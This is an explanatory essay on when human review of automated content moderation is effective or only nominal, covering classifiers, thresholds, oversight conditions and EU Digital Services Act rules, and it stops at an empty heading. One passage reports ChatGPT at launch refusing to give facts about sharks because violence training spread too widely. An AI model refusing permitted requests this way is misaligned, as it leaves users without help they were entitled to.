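# When human review of automated content moderation works and when it is only nominal

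## How automated moderation works and where people enter it

Content moderation is how an online platform sets rules for what people may publish and enforces them, such as by removing a post, labelling it, showing it to fewer people or suspending the account that posted it. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, states in *How technology detects violations* that it removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically. Developers of generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) similarly decide what their systems may produce, and software applies those decisions to each request.

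Lawmakers and companies often respond to this automation by requiring human review, hoping to restore accountability. In human review, a person examines a decision, a sample of decisions or a policy, and has the power to change it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 studies on applications built on language models, follows Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. How much a reviewer can contribute to accountability depends on where in the process the review happens and what the reviewer can change at that point.

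### A post on a platform

When a user posts a picture of a newspaper headline about public health, what happens to it depends first on decisions staff made long before. Policy staff have defined misinformation, engineers have chosen the tools that look for it, and managers have set the confidence level at which those tools trigger action. They make these decisions at the rule-setting stage, when a platform or developer writes a policy, sets a threshold or adds an item to a list of banned content. Only insiders can act directly at this stage. At Meta, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), expert teams set the policies, train the models and check their performance, while regulators and outside experts can give feedback.

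Once the picture is up, software can examine it in several ways. Hash matching finds copies of known files by comparing the picture's digital fingerprint with a stored bank of fingerprints. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces the method from YouTube's copyright tool Content ID, which the company announced in 2007, to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to detect child sexual abuse material. Hash matching can find only what someone has already judged and added to the bank. A classifier can deal with new material. It learns from examples that people have labelled and scores how likely each post is to break a rule. Platforms can also give a large language model the written policy as a prompt and ask whether the post complies. By January 2025, Meta had begun using language models to get what it called a "second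 opinion" on some content before it acted.

Meta explains in *How enforcement technology works* (2022) that one model predicts whether a post contains, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. The confidence threshold is the classifier score above which a system acts without waiting for a person. In a hypothetical example, a platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers and leave the rest alone. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that worked this way, removing posts automatically only at a very high level of confidence.

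A post in the middle band joins a queue that software ranks. In *How We Review Content*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Meta directors King and Gotimer describe a ranking based on how widely content spreads, how severe the harm is and how likely a violation is. They expected reviewers to see fewer low-severity reports about posts that reach few people. A report from another user does not guarantee human review, since Meta lets software decide whether to act on a report when it can analyse the content. A reviewer who does receive the post may get extra context, because the same words can have different meanings. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives the example of a slur that one person uses as hate speech and another as self-empowerment. The reviewer can also escalate a hard case to specialists.

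If the platform takes the picture down, the user ordinarily receives a notice and can appeal. Everything from detection to appeal is the enforcement stage, in which software or staff apply a policy to a particular post or account. The user, the reviewer and the appeals staff can all act at this stage, but only on this one picture. It is uncertain how much of the review and appeals work people will do in future. PYMNTS reported in *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* that Meta plans to move enforcement work from outside vendors to AI systems over the next few years. In that plan, Meta reserves the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts for people, but it doesn't promise the same for appeals over single posts.

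### A request to a chatbot or image generator

Now suppose someone asks an image generator for a cartoon of a serving head of government in prison clothes. Here, too, the rule-setting stage comes first, when the developer writes a policy on pictures of real people. That policy can affect the response in several ways. During training, the developer rewards the model for following the policy, so the model itself learns to comply with some requests and refuse others. The developer, or another company that builds a product on the model, also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's request and that the user usually cannot see. A filter may check the request before the model processes it, and a second filter may check the picture before the user gets it.

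The user gets the cartoon, an altered version (perhaps with a fictional politician) or a refusal. This is the generation stage, when an AI system produces, alters or refuses content under its developer's instructions. It takes seconds, and in a public chatbot no employee reads the output first. In a hospital or a bank, a professional may review the output before it affects anyone. Chaturvedi and colleagues emphasize this difference. They argue that human review can be an effective safeguard if a person sees the output before anyone acts on it. Where the output takes effect directly, they rely more on the system's own ability to abstain and on monitoring after release.

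Power over the cartoon therefore lies with the people who trained the model, wrote the system prompt or configured the filters. The user can rephrase the request or complain, but complaining is harder than on a platform because the user may not be told which rule led to a refusal, and may not recognize a silently altered picture as the result of a decision. Outsiders also have trouble inspecting the rules because providers change model weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, so an inspection one week may not describe the system running the next.

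### One policy, many decisions

In both processes, a few upstream policies (rules, thresholds, list entries or prompts) determine many downstream decisions (the individual outcomes of applying them). Meta illustrates the limits of matching with three images: a misleading headline about public health, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. A system that matches too strictly misses the screenshot, while one that matches too loosely also removes the accurate version. Meta says that an over-aggressive setting could remove millions of permitted posts.

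Suppose our user posted the accurate version, appealed and won. The reviewer decided correctly, but the system will still remove the next copy of the same picture, because the appeal reversed one removal without changing the matching rule. Only someone who can change the rule can stop the error. With millions of removals a day, no team could correct the mistakes one post at a time.

Changing a threshold also affects many posts at once. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence" before taking content down. With the invented figures above, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would change the treatment of every post that scores between the two, without a reviewer having looked at any of them. Chaturvedi and colleagues discuss a similar threshold in tools that flag unsupported chatbot answers. They point out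 that no threshold is right everywhere, because whoever sets it trades false alarms against missed errors. They call the choice an accountability decision as well as a technical one, and want the reasons for it recorded. Their argument applies to moderation too, where wrong removals and missed threats also harm different people.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists three approaches to human oversight. A human in the loop, such as a moderator working through a queue, decides each case. A human on the loop monitors the running system and steps in when something looks wrong, such as a sudden rise in successful appeals in one language that a quality team notices. A human in command, such as an executive who approves automatic removal for a new category of content, decides whether and how the organisation uses the system.

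The jobs can overlap. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, includes a "stop-the-line" power in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Operators who suspect a systemic fault should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, which gives people on the loop some command over it. System-level audits also connect monitoring to rule-setting, because experts review a representative sample of decisions in order to correct the policy or model behind them.

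The EDPS's earlier paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This argument is persuasive for a medical diagnosis or a welfare claim but fits moderation less well, because software acts on most posts before a moderator sees them, and a moderator who does step in corrects one case while the rule goes on producing others.

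### Nominal review and the seven conditions

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. This is nominal review, in which an organisation records that a review took place although the reviewer could not, or in practice did not, change the outcome on the merits. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), contrasts meaningful oversight with "a token gesture".

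Nominal review is hard to recognise from the numbers alone. A low override rate (the share of machine recommendations that a reviewer rejects) could mean that reviewers accept recommendations without checking them or that the machine is usually right, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. Telling them apart requires looking at the circumstances in which the reviewer works.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the most exact account of those circumstances. An overseer is effective, on their definition, if and only if he or she has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a spam filter may need less of each than a system that reports people to the police. For moderation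 it helps to divide these general requirements into more practical ones, and to add one that the structure of moderation makes necessary:

1. Time. The reviewer needs long enough to consider the case. The EDPS cites content moderators who must assess flagged material within seconds, and its checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift.
2. Competence. The reviewer must know the language, the subject and the ways in which the system tends to fail. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition, but they doubt that anyone could meet its terms without it.
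3. Information. The reviewer must see the evidence: the post in its context, the rule at issue and the reason why software flagged it.
4. Independent judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn review into confirmation. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show the machine's output only after the reviewer has formed a view.
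5. Authority to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the reviewer's decision by default.
6. Incentive to disagree. Disagreement must not cost the reviewer more than agreement does. Even a well-meant duty to file a report after every override may discourage overrides.
7. A route by which a finding changes the upstream policy. When a reviewer finds that a rule, threshold, list entry or prompt caused the error, the finding must reach someone who can change it and who has to respond.

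The first six conditions come from the literature on oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci name time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives, and the law firm DLA Piper has a similar list that includes independence. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments, staff could in theory override a wrong debt notice and understood enough to do so. But management rewarded volume, according to the EDPS, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

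The seventh condition is needed because a single policy governs many decisions. A moderator who meets the first six can correct the decision on the headline picture every time it reaches the queue without affecting the copies that never reach it. Parts of the oversight literature come close to this condition. Sterz and colleagues imagine an admissions officer who disregards a faulty recommendation and reports the problem to the system's provider. The EDPS checklist goes further by including root-cause analysis after failures and the use of feedback from affected people to retrain or update the system.

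Platforms already use reviewers' decisions to train their classifiers. Meta says its technology becomes more accurate after thousands of these decisions. But a reviewer's decision on a post records only whether the post breaks the rule as written, so training on these decisions can make a classifier apply a bad rule more consistently. If reviewers have been deferring to the classifier, the new training data will also contain its old mistakes.

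## The argument over whether a required human justification restores accountability

The seven conditions describe what a reviewer needs in order to change an outcome. Why a person should have to justify the outcome at all is a separate question. The usual answer is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restricting what someone may say requires a reason.
2. The reason must come from someone who is answerable for it.
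3. Software is not answerable for anything.
4. Therefore a human must justify the restriction.

The conclusion could mean that a person must justify every removal, the rule behind the removals, or the instructions a developer gives a model. Someone who accepts all three premises can still doubt that having a moderator approve each removal would make anyone more accountable.

### Testing the premises

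Two papers argue that large platforms, although privately owned, must justify restricting speech, as governments are widely expected to. Dietrich (2024), in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, notes that a host may exclude someone from her garden party because she dislikes his politics, but a city council may not ban him from the market for that reason. Dietrich argues that the largest social networks are more like the market, because they invite everybody, host much of public debate and write most of the rules for it. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that platforms must justify how they use their power to limit basic freedoms because they lack the constitutional authority or democratic approval that a state can claim. Both arguments are persuasive for the largest platforms but weaker for something like a chess forum.

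If companies owe reasons for removing posts, they also owe reasons for leaving posts up. Dietrich points out that hate speech can frighten its targets into silence, so a decision to leave an abusive post up may also limit what someone says. A duty to explain only removals would not protect the people whom such posts silence.

Whether a required justification restores accountability depends on what accountability involves. Bovens's account combines giving reasons to a forum with possible consequences, but the person who gives the reasons need not be the one who faces the consequences. A company can answer to a court for a removal that no employee looked at. A moderator at an outside vendor may also type a reason without making anyone accountable, because the user cannot question it and the platform faces no consequences if it is a bad one.

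Requiring a human justification can even put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. A moderator who has a few seconds to approve a classifier's removal could be blamed in this way for a mistake that began with a manager's choice of threshold. Holding reviewers responsible may make them more careful, which experiments can test, but it cannot give them control they lack.

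The premise that software is not answerable is true in Bovens's sense, since a classifier cannot face consequences. It implies that someone else must answer for the software's decisions, but not that a human must make them. A company could let software remove a post and still have to defend the removal afterwards.

A human reviewer may also be useful for purposes other than answering for decisions. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price list six roles that a human in the loop can fill. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman apply the list to moderation in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

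| Role | Purpose | Griffin and Stallman's view of it in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors and bias | Among the most relevant |
| Justificatory | To make the system more legitimate by giving reasons | Among the most relevant |
| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the people affected | Doubtful, because a badly paid worker's quick glance does little for anyone's dignity |
| Accountability | To allocate liability or blame | Less relevant, because EU law already governs platforms' liability |
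| Interface | To link the system to its users | Among the most relevant, together with giving reasons |
| "Warm body" | To preserve human jobs | A very bad reason, given moderators' working conditions |

Griffin and Stallman give little weight to accountability, the role that the argument from answerability depends on, because the law already holds the company liable. If they are right, requiring a human justification in the EU mainly adds explanations and corrections. Where no such law exists, their reason does not apply, but holding a vendor's moderator accountable would still be a poor substitute for holding the company accountable.

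Explaining decisions to users and correcting errors can also compete for a reviewer's time. A reviewer who writes careful replies to users may correct only a few errors, while an auditor may correct thousands without explaining any of them. The choice between reviewing individual decisions and reviewing the system is partly a choice between explanation and correction.

### The case for reviewing each decision

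Fischman-Afori makes the fullest case for individual review, in *Content Moderation by AI Systems*. She starts from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. There, accountability means that an authority acts transparently, gives reasons, submits to outside review and hears the people it affects. This account puts less weight on consequences than Bovens's does, but it gives the affected person a definite role in the process. Fischman-Afori wants platforms to adopt three protections from administrative law.

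Fischman-Afori begins with the need for reasons that users can understand. The more a decision matters to someone, and the more closely it concerns that person's own case, the fuller the explanation should be. Without one, the user has nothing to appeal against. She sees a difficulty for AI systems because they assess a post by its similarity to past cases and do not weigh its particular circumstances. An accurate description of how the system reached its output may therefore mean nothing to the user. She concludes that a duty to explain is not enough and that users may need an appeal body that can give a meaningful reason of its own.

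That body should exercise human discretion. In administrative law, the rule against fettering discretion allows an official to follow a policy but requires them to remain willing to depart from it when a case calls for that. Fischman-Afori doubts that a system built on statistical correlations can comply with this rule, and she warns that software handling an appeal may repeat the mistake that led to it. She wants a person to consider the case on its own facts, at least where a removal affects an important interest such as political speech.

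The remaining protection Fischman-Afori proposes is a hearing, in which the user can supply facts that the reviewer lacks. Under the American doctrine of fair use, for example, whether someone may reuse a copyrighted clip depends heavily on how they use it. Offensive but lawful posts can often be read in more than one way, and the people who wrote them may be able to explain what they meant. Hearings may also build trust. Fischman-Afori cites research on procedural justice which found that people who take part in a fair process are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them.

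She anticipates the objection that this would be slow and expensive and that people might not decide any better than machines. "All this may be true," she writes, but efficiency is not the highest value and protecting rights costs money. This is a good answer to a company that prefers not to pay, but a weaker one to the doubt about quality, because a right to human discretion is worth little if the reviewer is too hurried to exercise it. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. If two people post the same picture and their reviewers are each free to depart from the policy, one picture may stay up while the other comes down.

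### The case for reviewing the system

The opposing case begins with the volume of moderation decisions. Griffin and Stallman report that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who wrote *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that at volumes like these, even the small share of decisions that users appeal would overwhelm any workforce of practical size.

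How far this is true depends on the share of removals that users appeal. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderators at 15,000. If every one of YouTube's comment removals led to an appeal, each moderator in a workforce of that size would face about 1,200 appeals per working day. If users appealed 1 per cent of the removals, each would face about 12. The number of removals therefore rules out human review of every one. Human review of every appeal may still be feasible, depending on how many people appeal, how long a proper review takes and what else the reviewers have to do.

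Griffin and Stallman also question the quality of the review. Moderators already work to demanding quotas and rigid procedures, and automation bias makes people poor at catching a machine's mistakes. More cases would leave reviewers less time for each one, so more of the review would be nominal. They add that lawmakers who wanted a large workforce to correct the machines would presumably have regulated its pay, training and conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law that gives users a right to complain about moderation decisions, hardly regulates these.

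Even careful individual reviews might leave the upstream policy unchanged. Griffin and Stallman doubt that appeal decisions would guide later ones as court judgments can, because posts are too varied and platforms revise their guidelines too often for a stable body of precedent to form. They add that a platform can word its response to a ruling so narrowly that little else changes, and cite a study that found this problem with the Oversight Board, the body Meta created in 2020 to hear appeals from users.

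Griffin and Stallman propose system-level audits by a smaller workforce of policy experts with better training and pay. These reviewers would need to know what triggered a flag and give feedback specific enough to improve the software. If a classifier confuses news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, for example, a reviewer could identify the features that distinguish them. With hash matching, reviewers would look for flaws in how files enter the bank, where one correction can prevent many wrong matches. Such audits meet the seventh condition by design, and Griffin and Stallman believe that the Digital Services Act permits them in place of human review of every complaint.

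Dietrich shares Fischman-Afori's concern for freedom of expression but also favours a systemic approach, after rejecting three ways of reviewing individual decisions. He argues that reviewing every deletion fails because of scale and overwork, reasons Griffin and Stallman also give. Reviewing only difficult cases would save time, but software would have to pick them out, and he sees no reason to expect it to identify hard cases any better than it decides them. If it treats certain words as clear signs of hate speech, it may delete an ironic post that uses them without anyone seeing it.

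A right to complain would instead let users choose the cases. Dietrich objects that such a right works only while most people don't use it, and that people with the least trust in the process, including members of groups that have suffered discrimination, may be the least likely to complain. The Oversight Board received about 20,000 cases when it began work in October 2020 and accepted six in its first three months. By April 2024 it had reassessed no more than 115.

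He thinks the remaining option is for independent experts to monitor the whole system regularly, with the platform legally required to correct the faults they find. The experts would study both complaints and a random sample of deletions, since complaints alone would give a distorted picture.

### When a sound system wrongs a person

Systemic review does not provide a remedy for individual mistakes. If an audit finds that 99.99 per cent of a platform's removals are correct, and the platform removes a million posts a day, it still removes a hundred posts wrongly each day, and the audit does not restore them. Averages can also hide unfairness. Huang uses the same percentage to argue that even this small share of errors would be worrying if most of them fell on LGBTQ users or racial minorities. An audit can detect that pattern if it compares groups.

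Dietrich concedes that monitoring after the fact gives users no individual right to a review or to the return of their posts. He defends it by arguing that nothing better is possible, quoting Douek's view that enforcement that tolerates some errors is the only option between severe limits on speech and no moderation at all. He also argues that a wrongful deletion is usually less serious than traditional censorship, which silences particular people or opinions, because it happens occasionally and more or less at random and leaves the user free to post again. Dietrich accepts that this defence weakens if the system's errors concentrate on one group. It is also weak when timing matters, since someone whose video of a protest is deleted on the day of the protest gains little from being able to post it a month later.

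Griffin and Stallman make their own exception for people who completely lose access to a platform. Because losing an account can harm a person's income, reputation and emotional life, they think these people should generally be able to appeal to a human representative, except in narrow cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. The appeal should involve a real exchange with the user. If machine learning caused the mistake, the reviewer should also see that the system learns from it, for example by relabelling the posts that misled the classifier.

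This exception narrows the disagreement considerably. Fischman-Afori insists on human discretion at least where an important interest is at stake, and Griffin and Stallman accept it where someone loses all access. They differ over single posts that matter a great deal, such as a candidate's statement shortly before an election. The type of penalty is a poor guide to the stakes here, because deleting one post looks minor to the platform. Often only the user can explain why the deletion matters, which is an argument for letting users be heard even in a system that relies mainly on audits.

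### Reasons for rules

Justifying a rule when setting it seems to avoid the problem of scale, because one proper justification could cover every removal under the rule. But this works only if enforcement follows the rule.

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, doubt that requiring a human justification restores accountability when language models enforce the policy. They begin with the legal distinction between rules and standards. The drafter of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, makes the important choices in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves those choices to whoever applies it, in light of the circumstances. Facebook's written policy has moved towards rules. Its section on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, with detailed definitions, examples and exceptions, before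 Meta cut it to roughly 1,300.

Keydar and colleagues argue that enforcement has moved away from rules a person can point to. When early software removed a post for containing a banned word, a moderator could point to the word. Later classifiers still derived their decisions from human labels. A large language model applies its own patterns, learned from vast amounts of text. Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions", because each pattern acts like a tiny rule and the model combines enormous numbers of them with different weights. Nobody at the platform wrote these rules or can list them, so a policy manager who defends the published rule has not defended the patterns that decided a particular case.

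They illustrate this with a small test of Google's Gemini. They gave the model a one-sentence definition of hate speech and a common antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of American media. The model classified the claim as hate speech when it was unattributed or attributed to the political strategist Steve Bannon, but not when it was attributed to the *New York Times*. A human judge might also care who made the claim, but the definition did not mention sources, and the researchers could not determine which learned pattern had changed the result.

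The test shows that a model can rely on considerations outside its written instructions, but not how often this happens on a platform, since it involved one model and three versions of one sentence. The short definition also left a great deal open, and a 1,300-word policy might leave less. Keydar and colleagues think that strict additional training could bring a model closer to the written rule but reduce the sensitivity to context that makes language models attractive for moderation.

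Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, believes that language models follow a policy more consistently than people. In a talk that Iyer (2024) reproduces in *Transcript*, he describes moderators who read the rules once, form a rough idea of them and follow that until someone corrects them. Few could apply a hundred-page policy to a thousand posts a day, and many leave within months. When Facebook first outsourced decisions about nudity to India, moderators told to remove anything else "sexually explicit" took down pictures of people kissing and holding hands. A model can receive the full policy with every post.

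Willner says that twelve Facebook employees with a year's experience agreed only about 40 per cent of the time on which material to report as child sexual abuse. At OpenAI, he says, he and a few engineers needed only a week or two to get GPT-4 to agree with his own decisions more than 90 per cent of the time. The figures don't measure the same thing, since the first is agreement among twelve people and the second is a model's agreement with one expert on a different task. Both come from a practitioner's talk, not a controlled comparison. Still, they make it hard to believe that human enforcement ever followed written rules closely.

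Willner and Keydar et al. could both be right. A model may agree with a policy's author nine times in ten and still rely on patterns that nobody can inspect, especially where the policy is vague. A model can also repeat a mistake in every similar case, whereas a moderator who misreads a rule affects only the cases they handle. Willner argues that a single stable set of biases is easier to study than those of a changing workforce, but this is an advantage only if someone studies them. Keydar et al. want oversight agencies to audit moderation tools regularly and publish the results, which would let outsiders check whether a platform's reasons for its rules apply to what the system does.

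Outside reviewers now focus mainly on the wording of policies. In one of the Oversight Board's first cases, Facebook argued that the Board should judge the outcome, and that it was irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the post. In Bovens's terms, the company was willing to let the forum judge the rule and the result but not the process connecting them.

### Reasons for decisions and for a model's instructions

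During enforcement, someone may write the reason for a decision after it has been made. Willner says that a moderator who made a thousand decisions yesterday almost certainly can't explain a particular one today. When a reviewer upholds a classifier's removal, the written explanation may likewise have little to do with the score that caused the removal.

A reason given after a removal can still have value. An appeals reviewer can justify the removal on grounds the classifier did not use, much as a court can uphold a decision for its own reasons. But if the reviewer would have upheld the removal even without finding a good reason, the review is nominal, however well written the explanation is.

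Language models can easily produce such explanations, citing the clause that a post supposedly broke and describing how it applies. Willner calls these "reason-shaped answers" and argues that whether the model is really reasoning hardly matters for moderation. If staff disagree with a decision, they can ask the model to explain it, change the policy text in response and see whether the model behaves differently. Keydar and colleagues object that the answers give only the impression of explainability.

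Willner's test is reasonable for repairing a system, because staff can check whether their change worked. Users cannot run that test, though they can dispute the clause cited in the model's explanation, which is better than receiving no explanation. The model also cannot answer for its explanation. The text becomes a justification, in the sense the argument from answerability requires, only when an identifiable person adopts it and has to defend it or reverse the decision.

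At the generation stage, even a good reason for an instruction may not explain what the system produces. Willner recalls that ChatGPT, at launch, would not give users facts about sharks. OpenAI had trained the model not to help people plan violence or describe violence graphically, but the training affected far more than that. Anyone at OpenAI could have justified the aim, but that reason would not have justified refusing to discuss sharks.

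A moderator who checked single answers would help little here, because the same training shapes the model's other answers too. Willner notes that developers steer models partly through examples of good and bad responses, and that choosing these examples is a kind of content moderation, with the same disagreements over where a category ends. At this stage, accountability depends on people who test what the instructions do across many requests and who can change the instructions or the training when the results don't fit the reason for the instructions.

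### Easy and hard cases

Huang separates easy cases from hard ones to decide which need an individual justification. In easy cases the answer is clear, and users mainly want it to be correct and quick. Huang judges these decisions by accuracy, speed and transparency, meaning that the platform tells users about decisions and publishes information about how the system performs. In hard cases reasonable people disagree about the answer, so accuracy is a poor test. A platform earns acceptance for these decisions by justifying them with reasons and letting the people affected take part.

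A case can become hard in four ways, according to Huang:

- The facts or the context may be unclear. "Cheesehead" is an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur.
- The rule may be vague. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for banning "praise" and "support" of dangerous people without giving examples of either.
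- Two rules may conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its ban on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
- The wording of a rule may conflict with its purpose or with a higher principle. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", which its rules required, and the Board overturned the removal because it violated the company's own values and human rights standards.

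In the last three, the difficulty lies in the upstream policy, so the best response may be to change the rule. Willner makes a related point with the napalm photograph. Most people readily agree that Facebook should allow pictures that have won a Pulitzer Prize, but it is hard to make sure every moderator knows which pictures those are. A person had to settle the conflict of values once, but after that, further copies were easy cases.

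Huang's division would greatly reduce the number of individual justifications a platform has to write, since Meta describes most cases as simple. Huang suggests that language models could do the first sorting of cases, but Dietrich's objection that software may miss the cases it finds hard applies here too. Better models may reduce the problem, but a person who sees only the cases a model has marked as hard cannot tell how many hard cases the model missed. To find out, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the cases marked as easy, and users whose cases fell into that group would need a way to complain.

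## What the law requires of human review and how it is tested

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), software may remove a post or suspend an account without anyone reviewing the case. EU law lets users complain, and in most moderation a person does not have to be involved until they do. Two other EU laws could require more human involvement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software alone makes about people, and the AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems.

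### From published terms to outside settlement

Suppose a user in Lyon posts the accurate version of the headline picture and a platform removes it. Under Article 14 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022), the platform's terms must already have listed any restrictions on what users may post. They must also have described its moderation policies and tools, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review", in plain language. The platform must tell users about significant changes to the terms, but Article 14 does not require it to give reasons for a rule or consult anyone. The article also does not expressly require it to publish the settings that decide many cases, such as a confidence threshold or the criteria for adding a file to a hash bank.

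When a platform removes the picture, Article 17 entitles the user to a statement of reasons. The platform must explain what it did, which facts it relied on, which law or term the picture broke and why, and how to appeal. It must also disclose whether software detected the picture or helped to decide the case. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, cuts off a user's income from it or suspends an account, but not when it removes deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Software can fill in every field of the statement, and no identifiable person has to write, sign or defend it.

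Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, which partly addresses Dietrich's concern about people silenced by abusive posts. If the complaint shows that the picture broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must send the user a reasoned decision whatever the result. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise these decisions and forbids platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

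A user who still disagrees can go to an outside settlement body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise and pay their members regardless of who wins. They normally have 90 days to decide. The user pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. These rules protect the reviewer's independence and incentives much better than Article 20 does. But the body has no authority to change the outcome, because its decisions don't bind the platform. A user who wants a binding decision has to go to court.

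The remedies in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to the removed picture. The platform must reverse its decision, but neither article requires it to correct the matching rule that caused the removal. Regulators review the settlement bodies' reports for systematic problems, but they are required to identify only problems in how those bodies work.

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA deal with policies. They require platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to freedom of expression, and act to reduce them. Repeated successful appeals could be useful evidence for that assessment. The seventh condition for effective review is that a reviewer's findings reach the people who control the threshold, but Article 20 sets no procedure for this.

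### A person for every complaint, or a supervised system

Lawyers can read Article 20(6) as requiring a person to take part in deciding each complaint, or as requiring people to supervise the system that decides complaints. Under the second reading, software could reject the complaint from the user in Lyon without anyone looking at it.

The wording of Article 20(6) supports the individual reading. The provision applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 concerns the platform's reasoned decision on the content at issue in a particular complaint. If software alone rejects that complaint, the decision rests solely on automated means, however carefully staff supervise the software. The provision also uses "and" to join its requirement of staff supervision to its requirement that decisions not rest solely on automated means. If supervising the system were enough, the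 second requirement would add very little.

Griffin and Stallman defend the systemic reading in their Verfassungsblog article. They argue that "supervision" leaves room for a high-level role, and they rely on Recital 58, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, which calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". They stress that this refers to review of systems, not of complaints. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive supports their reading. Its Article 17(9) expressly makes decisions to block or remove uploads subject to human review, so the legislators knew how to require review of decisions.

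On the wording alone, the individual reading is more persuasive. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and Griffin and Stallman do not address the reference back to paragraph 5. But the individual reading may protect users less than they expect. It sets no minimum for the person's part in the decision, and the qualification requirement applies to the supervisors, so review by a hurried moderator with little training might satisfy it.

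### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and examined its appeals process, but the defect it identified concerned a different part of Article 20. In October 2025, the Commission announced its provisional view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Commission found that users did not appear able to explain their appeals or supply supporting evidence. The Irish media regulator had passed on 97 complaints about possible DSA breaches for the investigation.

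A complaint form without a text box can make a review nominal, because the user may be the only person who knows that a picture is satire or that the headline in it is the corrected version. A reviewer who never receives that information fails the third condition, however much time and authority they have. Article 20 requires platforms to make it easy to submit complaints that are precise and properly supported, so the Commission could object to the form without settling who must decide a complaint.

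The case ended with commitments from Meta that the European Commission made legally binding, as it announced on 30 November 2026 in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months from then to carry them out. The Brussels Times reported in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* that users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. Meta will also make its form for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

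Meta thereby avoided a possible fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A spokesperson quoted in Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* said the changes would give users more detailed ways to appeal. In the German article *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), Ströbele Romero (2026) objected that problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain unsolved.

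That criticism is fair as far as review is concerned. The reported changes to appeals improve what a user can send, but they don't determine who will read it or how long that person will spend on it. They are also easier for a regulator to verify than changes to the review itself, because anyone can open the app and see whether the text box exists. To check whether reviewers take the text into account, a regulator would need decision times, staffing records and a sample of cases.

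### Human rights and stricter rules for some content

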